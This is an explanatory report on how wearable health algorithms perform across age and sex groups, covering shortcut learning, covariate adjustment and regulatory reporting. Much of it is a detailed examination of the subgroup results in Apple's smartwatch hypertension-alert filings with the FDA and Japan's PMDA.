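The heart-failure data may contain a real example of similar AUROCs with unequal sensitivity. When Straw and colleagues left sex out of the inputs, the AUROCs differed by only 0.4 points between women and men, but the model's miss rate was 3.8 points higher in women and its false-alarm rate was 3.0 points higher in men. A shared threshold would produce this pattern if men's scores were generally higher.

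An auditor can check whether a shared threshold causes a performance difference by choosing a separate threshold for each group using one set of people and testing those thresholds on another. In the Stanford heart-failure study, separate thresholds helped more than balanced training data.

### Age and sex as shortcuts

A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a pattern that predicts the condition in its training data but isn't a sign of the condition. If most people with hypertension in the training data are old, the model can score well by recognising age. It will then tend to miss younger people with hypertension and wrongly flag healthy older people.

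Leaving age and sex out of the inputs doesn't prevent this. *Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement* (Wang, McGagh and colleagues, 2026) describes Sensori, a model trained on wrist movement from 91,037 people in the UK and China, without using anyone's sex. Sensori condenses each day of movement into 768 numbers. Using data from UK Biobank, a large health study, the researchers fitted a simple linear model to predict sex from those numbers and tested it on other people.

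| Study | AUROC for sex |
|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 0.996 |
| China Kadoorie Biobank | 0.969 |
| English Longitudinal Study of Ageing | 0.988 |
| NHANES (United States) | 0.976 |

One day of data was enough for an AUROC of 0.995 in UK Biobank. The average and standard deviation of movement alone gave only 0.536 to 0.635 across the four studies, so most of the information is in the detailed pattern. Sensori's numbers also predicted age, with a correlation of 0.837 in UK Biobank. *Biosignal Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that pulse and ECG signals reveal age too.

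These results don't prove that a health model built on Sensori would be unfair. A model can contain information about sex without using it to predict a disease, and using it can be legitimate. *Development and validation of machine learning algorithms based on electrocardiograms* found that adding age and sex to ECG models brought small but significant improvements for almost every diagnosis.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) developed a more direct test in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*. They trained many versions of a medical-imaging model, encouraging some to encode age and discouraging others, and checked whether the versions that encoded age more strongly had larger performance gaps. In a chest X-ray task, they found this relationship when the training data was deliberately skewed by age, but not when it was balanced.

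How well a model encoded age was a poor predictor of its fairness. Among X-ray models that encoded age about equally well, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of life after balanced training and 47% after skewed training. A model for skin conditions encoded age strongly and detected acne much less often in older people. Changing how much age it encoded had no systematic effect on that gap, so the cause was probably something other than a shortcut.

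*Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) gives two checks for an auditor who has only a device's scores. The auditor can check whether scores rise with age among people without the disease, and how much the AUROC falls after matching people with and without the disease by age, as the vowel-recording study of COPD did. In one set of eye photographs, further training left the AUROC unchanged but nearly doubled how closely glaucoma scores followed age in healthy eyes. For a hypertension alert, scores that rise with age in healthy people would be less conclusive, because arteries stiffen with age even in people whose blood pressure is still normal.

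### When a gap disappears after adjustment

Covariate adjustment compares groups after statistically equalising other characteristics, such as disease severity. The adjusted gap is the difference that remains between otherwise similar people, while the unadjusted gap reflects what users in each group experience. Apple reports adjusted comparisons for its hypertension feature.

The hypothetical watch from the first section detects 85% of hypertension cases in women and 95% in men. Suppose the cuff readings also show how severe each case is.

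| Detected | Mild | Severe | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 36 of 48 (75%) | 32 of 32 (100%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| Men | 18 of 24 (75%) | 96 of 96 (100%) | 114 of 120 (95%) |

The watch does equally well for women and men with equally severe hypertension. It misses more women because 60% of their cases are mild, compared with 20% of men's. To adjust for this, an auditor can give both sexes the severity mix of the whole study, which is 36% mild and 64% severe:

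$$0.36 \times 75\% + 0.64 \times 100\% = 91\%$$

Adjusted sensitivity is 91% for both sexes, so the gap falls from 10 points to zero. (With only 24 mild cases in men, the adjusted gap has a margin of error of at least 8 points, so a smaller gap could remain.)

A maker could reasonably conclude that the watch reads women's signals as well as men's. Training it on more women would probably help little unless those women had mild hypertension, and better detection of mild cases would help both sexes.

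But the watch still misses hypertension in 15% of the women who have it and 5% of the men. Explaining the gap by severity doesn't help the women whose mild cases it misses. If mild hypertension needs treatment, the watch serves women less well, and reporting only the adjusted result would hide this. An audit should publish both the adjusted and unadjusted results and state which characteristics it adjusted for.

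Adjusting for characteristics such as signal quality or wear time can help to find the cause of a performance gap, but it also hides some of the ways a device fails people. If a sensor gets poor signals from older wearers, comparing only people with good signals could make the gap disappear without making the device any better for older people.

### Can the best possible model have unequal results?

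*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues) argues that even a model that predicts as well as possible for every group will usually have metrics that differ between groups. Suppose a watch can distinguish three levels of risk, its probabilities are exactly right at every age, and it alerts when the risk is above 50%.

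| Risk of hypertension | Younger people | Older people | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 700 | 300 | No |
| 30% | 200 | 300 | No |
| 80% | 100 | 400 | Yes |

Among younger people, 175 have hypertension and 80 of them get an alert, so sensitivity is 46%. Among older people, 425 have hypertension and 320 of them get an alert, so sensitivity is 75%. Specificity is higher in the younger group (98% versus 86%), while positive predictive value is 80% in both. No model could give more accurate probabilities from these three levels. The metrics differ because a larger share of the older people with hypertension have a clear signal.

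The maker could equalise sensitivity by alerting younger people at the 30% level, which would raise their sensitivity to 80% but increase false alarms among them from 20 to 160. It could instead withhold correct alerts from about 126 older people, which would help nobody. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) criticises this kind of "levelling down".

Pfohl and colleagues recommend a controlled comparison alongside the usual one. An auditor reweights the whole study so that its mix of signals matches the younger group's: 70% at the lowest risk level, 20% at the middle and 10% at the highest. Sensitivity in the reweighted study is 46%, the same as in the younger group, so the mix of signals explains the whole gap. If the watch performed worse on the same signals in younger people, a difference would remain.

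The most practical reply to this argument is that real models are rarely optimal, and Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't always distinguish a poorly fitted model from an optimal one. The comparison is also uninformative when signals identify the group almost perfectly, as Sensori's do for sex. Matching the women's signals would then mostly compare women with other women, so the difference would be close to zero however badly the model worked for them.

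A model is also optimal only for the inputs it receives. Chen and colleagues point out that measuring an additional variable can reduce noise that no amount of training would remove. If a manufacturer chose a sensor that works poorly on older people's wrists, it can't treat the resulting performance gap as unavoidable.

The argument also assumes that the data represent the intended users and that the reference standard is unbiased. Even if both are true, it doesn't settle whether the gap is acceptable, a question Pfohl and colleagues leave open. People whose hypertension goes undetected are harmed whether or not a better model was possible.

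The cause of a performance difference should affect the choice of remedy more often than the verdict on whether a device serves a group well. The main exception is an error in the reference standard, because in that case the device may work equally well for everyone.

| Cause | Do wearers get worse results? | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy or uninformative signal | Yes | A better sensor, or a second one |
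| Too few training examples | Yes | Recruit more people from the group |
| Milder or different disease | Yes | Improve detection of those cases |
| Errors in the reference standard | Not necessarily | Repeat the reference measurement |
| Less wear time | Yes | Require enough data before giving a result |
| One threshold for different scores | Yes, through more missed cases or more false alarms | Review the threshold with clinicians |
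| Age or sex as a shortcut | Yes, especially people unlike the typical patient | Train and test on people matched by age and sex |

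## What must makers report, and what does one smartwatch filing show?

Outside auditors depend on what makers publish, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, mostly advises makers to publish results by age and sex without requiring it. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) recommends that makers plan a subgroup analysis in advance, generally including sex and age, and account for everyone who enrolled. It also recommends that a maker without demographic data explain why the data are missing and how it has controlled the resulting risks.

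The FDA's draft guidance asks for enough people to detect a performance gap only if the maker makes a specific claim about a subgroup. Otherwise, "reasonable numbers" in each group are enough. The guidance was still a draft in December 2026. The FDA planned to finish it in fiscal 2026 only if resources allowed, according to MedTech Dive. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it is now a top priority for fiscal 2027.

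Two older FDA guidances, one on sex and one on age, race and ethnicity, are also only advice. Some rules for particular device types are binding. One, reproduced in Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2210*, requires makers of certain cardiovascular prediction devices to state the age and gender of the patients they studied, but it doesn't cover Apple's hypertension alert.

This applies only to software that legally counts as a medical device. Makers of sleep, stress and fitness scores can usually avoid FDA review by offering them for general wellness and making no claims about disease. The same watch can therefore have a sleep-apnoea alert that the FDA has reviewed and a sleep score that it hasn't.

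In the European Union, makers of medical devices must carry out a clinical evaluation. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires makers of high-risk systems to state in the instructions how well the system performs for specific groups, where appropriate, but this duty doesn't yet apply to medical devices.

Researchers have their own guidelines, which are voluntary unless a journal or funder requires them. Under TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for papers on clinical prediction models, researchers should report performance with confidence intervals, including in key subgroups. STANDING Together is a set of recommendations on describing who is in a health dataset and checking how a model performs in groups at risk of worse results.

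### What makers publish

*Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the public summaries of 692 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023. According to the abstract, 81.6% of the summaries did not report the ages of study participants. The results section counts 134 summaries with information on age, which would leave 80.6% without it. About 63% did not give the number of participants.

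A study can report participants' ages without showing how well a device works at each age. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) looked for subgroup information on 903 devices. Only 505 had a reported clinical study. Of these, 28.7% had information on sex subgroups and 23.2% on age subgroups, or 16% and 13% of all 903 devices.

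Other reviews give different percentages because they cover different devices and count different things. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found participants' sex in 43.5% of the summaries for 168 devices from 2024. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found no demographic information for 95.5% of devices and no assessment of bias for 91.3%.

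The FDA may have seen more than these summaries contain. Most of the devices are radiology software, so the percentages may not apply to wearables. Europe is harder to study because, according to Windecker and colleagues, it has no dedicated public list of authorised AI devices.

Many makers don't state the intended ages either. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* found no mention of age in 59.6% of 948 statements of what a device is for.

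### Apple's hypertension alert

Apple published more than most makers. The FDA (2025) clearance file includes a summary written by Apple that gives results by age and sex, each with a confidence interval.

The alert went through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which a maker shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Apple compared the alert with Viz HCM, software that helps hospital clinicians find signs of thickened heart muscle in an ECG. This equivalence concerns a device's purpose, technology and safety, so it doesn't mean that the alert works equally well for women and men.

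Apple enrolled 2,229 people without a previous diagnosis of hypertension and analysed data from 1,863 of them. Over 30 days, the watch alerted 41.2% of those with hypertension and gave no alert to 92.3% of those without it. The table shows the adjusted comparisons, with 95% intervals in brackets. A ratio below 1 means the group named first had a lower result.

| Comparison | Sensitivity ratio | Specificity ratio |
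|---|---|---|
| Under 60 / 60 and over | 0.69 (0.55–0.85) | 1.09 (1.04–1.15) |
| Women / men | 0.93 (0.77–1.12) | 0.97 (0.93–1.03) |

The watch is more likely to miss hypertension in people under 60 who have it, and more likely to give a false alarm to people aged 60 or over who don't.

Apple doesn't publish the sensitivity and specificity of each age group. As an illustration, the following assumed values fit both of the age ratios.

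| | Under 60 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 36% | 52% |
| Cases missed | 64% | 48% |
| Specificity | 94% | 86% |
| False alarms among people without hypertension | 6% | 14% |

These values also match the overall results if about a third of the people with hypertension and a fifth of those without it were 60 or over. That would make 25% of participants 60 or over, which is plausible because 15% were at least 65 and another 22% were between 55 and 65. The real percentages could differ because the ratios are adjusted.

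In this illustration, older people without hypertension get false alarms more than twice as often as younger ones, even though the specificity ratio is only 1.09. The ratio for missed cases is lower, at 1.3, but the gap in percentage points is larger (16, compared with 8 for false alarms).

Using one threshold for everyone could produce this pattern if scores rise with age. If scores in each group follow normal distributions with equal spread, the assumed values imply an AUROC of about 0.80 in younger people and 0.79 in older people. The model might rank people almost equally well in both age groups, and a lower threshold for younger people would detect more of their cases but also cause more false alarms. Apple could show whether this is so by publishing the AUROC for each age group.

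### Is the age gap acceptable?

In its summary for the FDA, Apple calls the higher sensitivity and lower specificity in older people "clinically acceptable due to the higher risk nature" of that group. Apple adds in its validation paper that older people warrant more proactive care.

This is a reasonable argument for accepting more false alarms in older people, because high blood pressure is more common among them and checking an alert with a cuff is cheap and safe. But it doesn't address younger people with hypertension, who get fewer correct alerts. Their short-term risk may be lower, but they could live with untreated hypertension for decades.

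A missed case may also go unnoticed for longer in a younger person than in an older one. According to the University of Utah, current guidelines recommend blood-pressure screening every year from age 40, but only every three to five years for younger adults without other risk factors. Apple's younger group covers ages 22 to 59, so its results can't show how many cases the watch misses in people under 40.

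Apple also had to meet minimum performance goals. Japan's regulator, the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA), approved the alert in November 2025 using the same US study. PMDA's *Review Summary* (2026) lists the goals as 30% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the overall results exceeded both.

The goals applied to all participants together. In the illustration, specificity in people aged 60 or over would be below the goal, at 86%. Even if the true specificity ratio were 1.04, the lower end of its interval, specificity in this group would be about 89.5%. This calculation uses the adjusted ratio as if it were unadjusted, so it doesn't prove that the alert would have failed in older people. But it shows why a minimum for each group would have been a stricter test than an overall minimum.

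### What adjusting for blood pressure changes

Apple adjusted its comparisons for age, sex, body mass index, race, and average systolic and diastolic blood pressure. The age ratios therefore compare people under and over 60 who are similar in the other respects, including blood pressure.

Blood pressure strongly affects the alert. Apple's study divides people into four categories according to their cuff readings.

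| Category | People | Alerted |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 970 | 46 (4.7%) |
| Elevated, but not hypertension | 308 | 53 (17.2%) |
| Stage 1 hypertension | 304 | 90 (29.6%) |
| Stage 2 hypertension | 281 | 151 (53.7%) |

The share of people who get an alert rises steadily with blood pressure. More than half of the 99 false alarms went to people with elevated blood pressure, who may benefit from seeing a doctor anyway.

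The watch would detect more hypertension in older people if their hypertension were more severe. Adjustment should remove most of that effect, but the sensitivity ratio is still 0.69. Apple suggests that the gap may reflect "more advanced disease or higher-risk vascular physiology" in older people. Higher blood pressure alone is unlikely to explain the remaining gap, although older people may have had hypertension for longer. The model may instead be responding partly to arteries that have stiffened with age, which would also explain the extra false alarms.

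The unadjusted gap matters at least as much to wearers as the adjusted one, because it includes the effect of any difference in hypertension severity between the groups.

Apple shows its unadjusted ratios only as points on a chart. If it reported how many people in each group had hypertension and how many of them got an alert, readers could calculate the unadjusted gaps in sensitivity. The same two counts for people without hypertension would let readers calculate the gaps in specificity.

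### Women and men

Apple concludes that there was "no clinically meaningful difference" between women and men after adjustment. The intervals are too wide to support this.

If half of the people with hypertension were women, a ratio of 0.93 would mean a sensitivity of about 43% in men and 40% in women. With men's sensitivity held at 43%, the interval for the ratio gives a range of 33% to 48% for women. The watch could therefore detect a slightly larger share of cases in women than in men, or it could miss 10 more cases per 100 in women than in men.

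The specificity interval has the same problem. If half of the people without hypertension were women, a ratio of 0.97 would mean false alarms in about 6% of men and 9% of women. The interval is compatible with a false-alarm rate in women that is roughly twice the rate in men, or about half of it.

Both estimates are slightly worse for women, although neither difference is statistically significant. The age results instead show a trade-off, with each group doing better on one metric. If both sex differences are real, a separate threshold for women couldn't remove both, because a lower threshold would detect more cases but also cause more false alarms.

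Apple set no statistical hypotheses for its subgroups, so it did not run an equivalence test. The published interval implies a 90% interval of about 0.79 to 1.09 for the sensitivity ratio. The watch would pass an equivalence test only with a margin of just over 20%, and few clinicians would call a difference that large negligible.

A strict test would need a much larger study. If the true sensitivity is 41% in both sexes, a study would need about 1,660 women and 1,660 men with hypertension to have an 80% chance of showing that sensitivity differs by less than 5 percentage points between them. Apple's study had 585 people with hypertension in total.

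Apple's conclusion about sex comes close to the kind of subgroup claim for which the FDA's draft guidance recommends an adequately powered analysis. Apple submitted its application six weeks after the draft appeared, but the recommendation wasn't binding.

### An impossible number of women

A participant table in Apple's validation paper contains an error that affects the comparison by sex. It lists women as 43.1% of the 2,229 people enrolled and 54.5% of the 1,863 analysed.

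$$0.431 \times 2{,}229 = 961 \qquad 0.545 \times 1{,}863 = 1{,}015$$

Everyone in the analysis had first enrolled, so Apple can't have analysed 1,015 women if it enrolled only 961. At least one percentage must be wrong.

One possible explanation is that Apple printed the men's share in one of the two columns. The effect on the drop-out rates depends on which column is wrong.

| Possible error | Women left out of the analysis | Men left out of the analysis |
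|---|---|---|
| 43.1% is the share of men enrolled | 253 of 1,268 (20%) | 113 of 961 (12%) |
| 54.5% is the share of men analysed | 113 of 961 (12%) | 253 of 1,268 (20%) |

The error could also be a misprint of some other number. The groups Apple used to develop the model were 54% to 57% women, so 54.5% is plausible for the analysis but not confirmed. Neither the clinical results in the FDA file nor the Japanese summary gives the number of women.

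The sensitivity ratio of 0.93 may still be correct despite the error, because Apple presumably calculated it from the original data. But readers can't tell whether women were more likely than men to be left out. Some people were left out because the watch collected too little data. If this happened more often with women, the published comparison would miss part of the gap.

The age figures don't have this problem. By these figures, Apple left out about 18% of participants under 55, 16% of those aged 55 to 64 and 11% of those aged 65 or over. In this study, at least, older people were more likely than younger ones to provide enough data.

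### The same study in Japan

The US and Japanese documents report slightly different numbers from the same study.

| Result | US documents | Japanese summary |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 241 / 585 (41.2%) | 243 / 589 (41.3%) |
| Specificity | 1,179 / 1,278 (92.3%) | 1,185 / 1,285 (92.2%) |
| Sensitivity ratio, under 60 / 60 and over | 0.69 (0.55–0.85) | 0.68 (0.55–0.84) |
| Specificity ratio, under 60 / 60 and over | 1.09 (1.04–1.15) | 1.09 (1.04–1.15) |
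| Sensitivity ratio, women / men | 0.93 (0.77–1.12) | 0.93 (0.77–1.12) |
| Specificity ratio, women / men | 0.97 (0.93–1.03) | 0.97 (0.93–1.01) |

The documents don't explain the differences, which are too small to change any conclusion. For the last ratio, the Japanese interval looks more likely to be correct. Intervals for ratios usually extend by about the same proportion in each direction, and 0.97 is about 4% from both 0.93 and 1.01.

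The PMDA labels the subgroup results "exploratory", a fairer description of comparisons made without hypotheses. Like Apple, though, it reports no clinically significant difference by sex after adjustment. It repeats the finding of higher sensitivity and lower specificity in older people, but omits the argument that their higher risk makes this acceptable.

The Japanese summary also reports 83 people for whom the watch had too little data to give a result. Fifteen had hypertension, and the sensitivity figure includes them as missed cases. Leaving them out would raise sensitivity from 41.3% to 42.3%. The other 68 did not have hypertension, and the specificity figure leaves them out. Including them as people who correctly received no alert would raise specificity from 92.2% to 92.6%.

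Both choices make the alert look slightly worse, so they are suitably cautious. A breakdown of the 83 people by age and sex would have shown whether the watch fails to give a result more often in some groups.

### False alarms over time and later updates

The watch makes a new assessment every 30 days, so the specificity for one period understates the chance of a false alarm over years of use. Apple followed 187 people without hypertension through six 30-day periods. Adjusted to match the main study's demographics, the share who received no alert in that time was 86.4% (95% interval 80.2% to 92.5%).

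If each month carried an independent 7.7% chance of a false alarm, only 62% of people (0.923⁶) would have avoided one over six months. False alarms therefore seem to recur in the same people, and most people who got one got it in the first month. Apple doesn't split these results by age. If older people start with a higher false-alarm rate, more than 13.6% of them would probably get a false alarm over six periods, but 187 people are too few to measure this precisely.

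The alert's performance by age and sex could also change with software updates. The FDA approved a plan that lets Apple make certain changes without a new application. These include retraining the model, adding demographic data as an input and changing the rule for sending an alert. Apple must first show that the updated version is not unacceptably worse than the original.

This non-inferiority test compares two versions of the software, not different sexes or age groups. An update could therefore pass overall even if sensitivity fell in a small group. Apple's plan includes demographic requirements for the test studies, but the public summary doesn't state what they are or whether each group has to pass separately.

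### What an alert means at different ages

The first section's estimates of how often an alert is correct at different ages come from an analysis that Cohen and colleagues published in the medical journal *JAMA* in February 2026. *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* (Lin, 2026) gives 95% intervals of 39% to 56% for the estimate of 47% in people under 30, and 76% to 86% for the estimate of 81% in people aged 60 or over.

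Cohen and colleagues applied Apple's overall sensitivity and specificity to every group, so the difference between 47% and 81% comes entirely from prevalence. Some news reports took these estimates to mean that the watch itself works differently at different ages. MedTech Dive wrote that the feature's performance "varied by age, race and ethnicity", and TechTarget's *Apple Watch could miss hypertension diagnoses in seniors* described gaps in detection, particularly among older adults.

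Apple's results suggest that sensitivity and specificity differ by age. The table repeats the calculation twice, first with Apple's overall figures, which reproduce the published results almost exactly, and then with the values assumed earlier. Those were 36% sensitivity and 94% specificity for younger people, and 52% and 86% for older people. Because these values are assumed, the last column is only an illustration.

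| Probability of hypertension | Before | Published | Recalculated with one sensitivity and specificity | Illustration with different values by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30, alert | 14% | 47% | 47% | 49% |
| 60 and over, alert | 45% | 81% | 81% | 75% |
| Under 30, no alert | 14% | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| 60 and over, no alert | 45% | 34% | 34% | 31% |

(The 9% in the third row probably differs from the published 10% because the 14% is rounded.)

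The published analysis may therefore somewhat overstate how reliable an alert is in older people. The illustration's figure is 75%, lower than the published 81% because older people get more false alarms in the illustration. It is just below the published interval, which doesn't allow for lower specificity at older ages. An alert is still more likely to be correct in an older person than in a younger one, because hypertension is much more common at older ages.

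The illustration also applies the sensitivity and specificity for everyone under 60 to people under 30. If sensitivity keeps falling at younger ages, an alert could be less reliable for them than the table suggests.

The headline about missed diagnoses in older people is partly right. With the assumed values, the watch would miss hypertension in 216 of every 1,000 wearers aged 60 or over, compared with 90 of every 1,000 under 30. It would miss more cases in the older group because hypertension is more common at that age, even though it detects a larger share of their cases.
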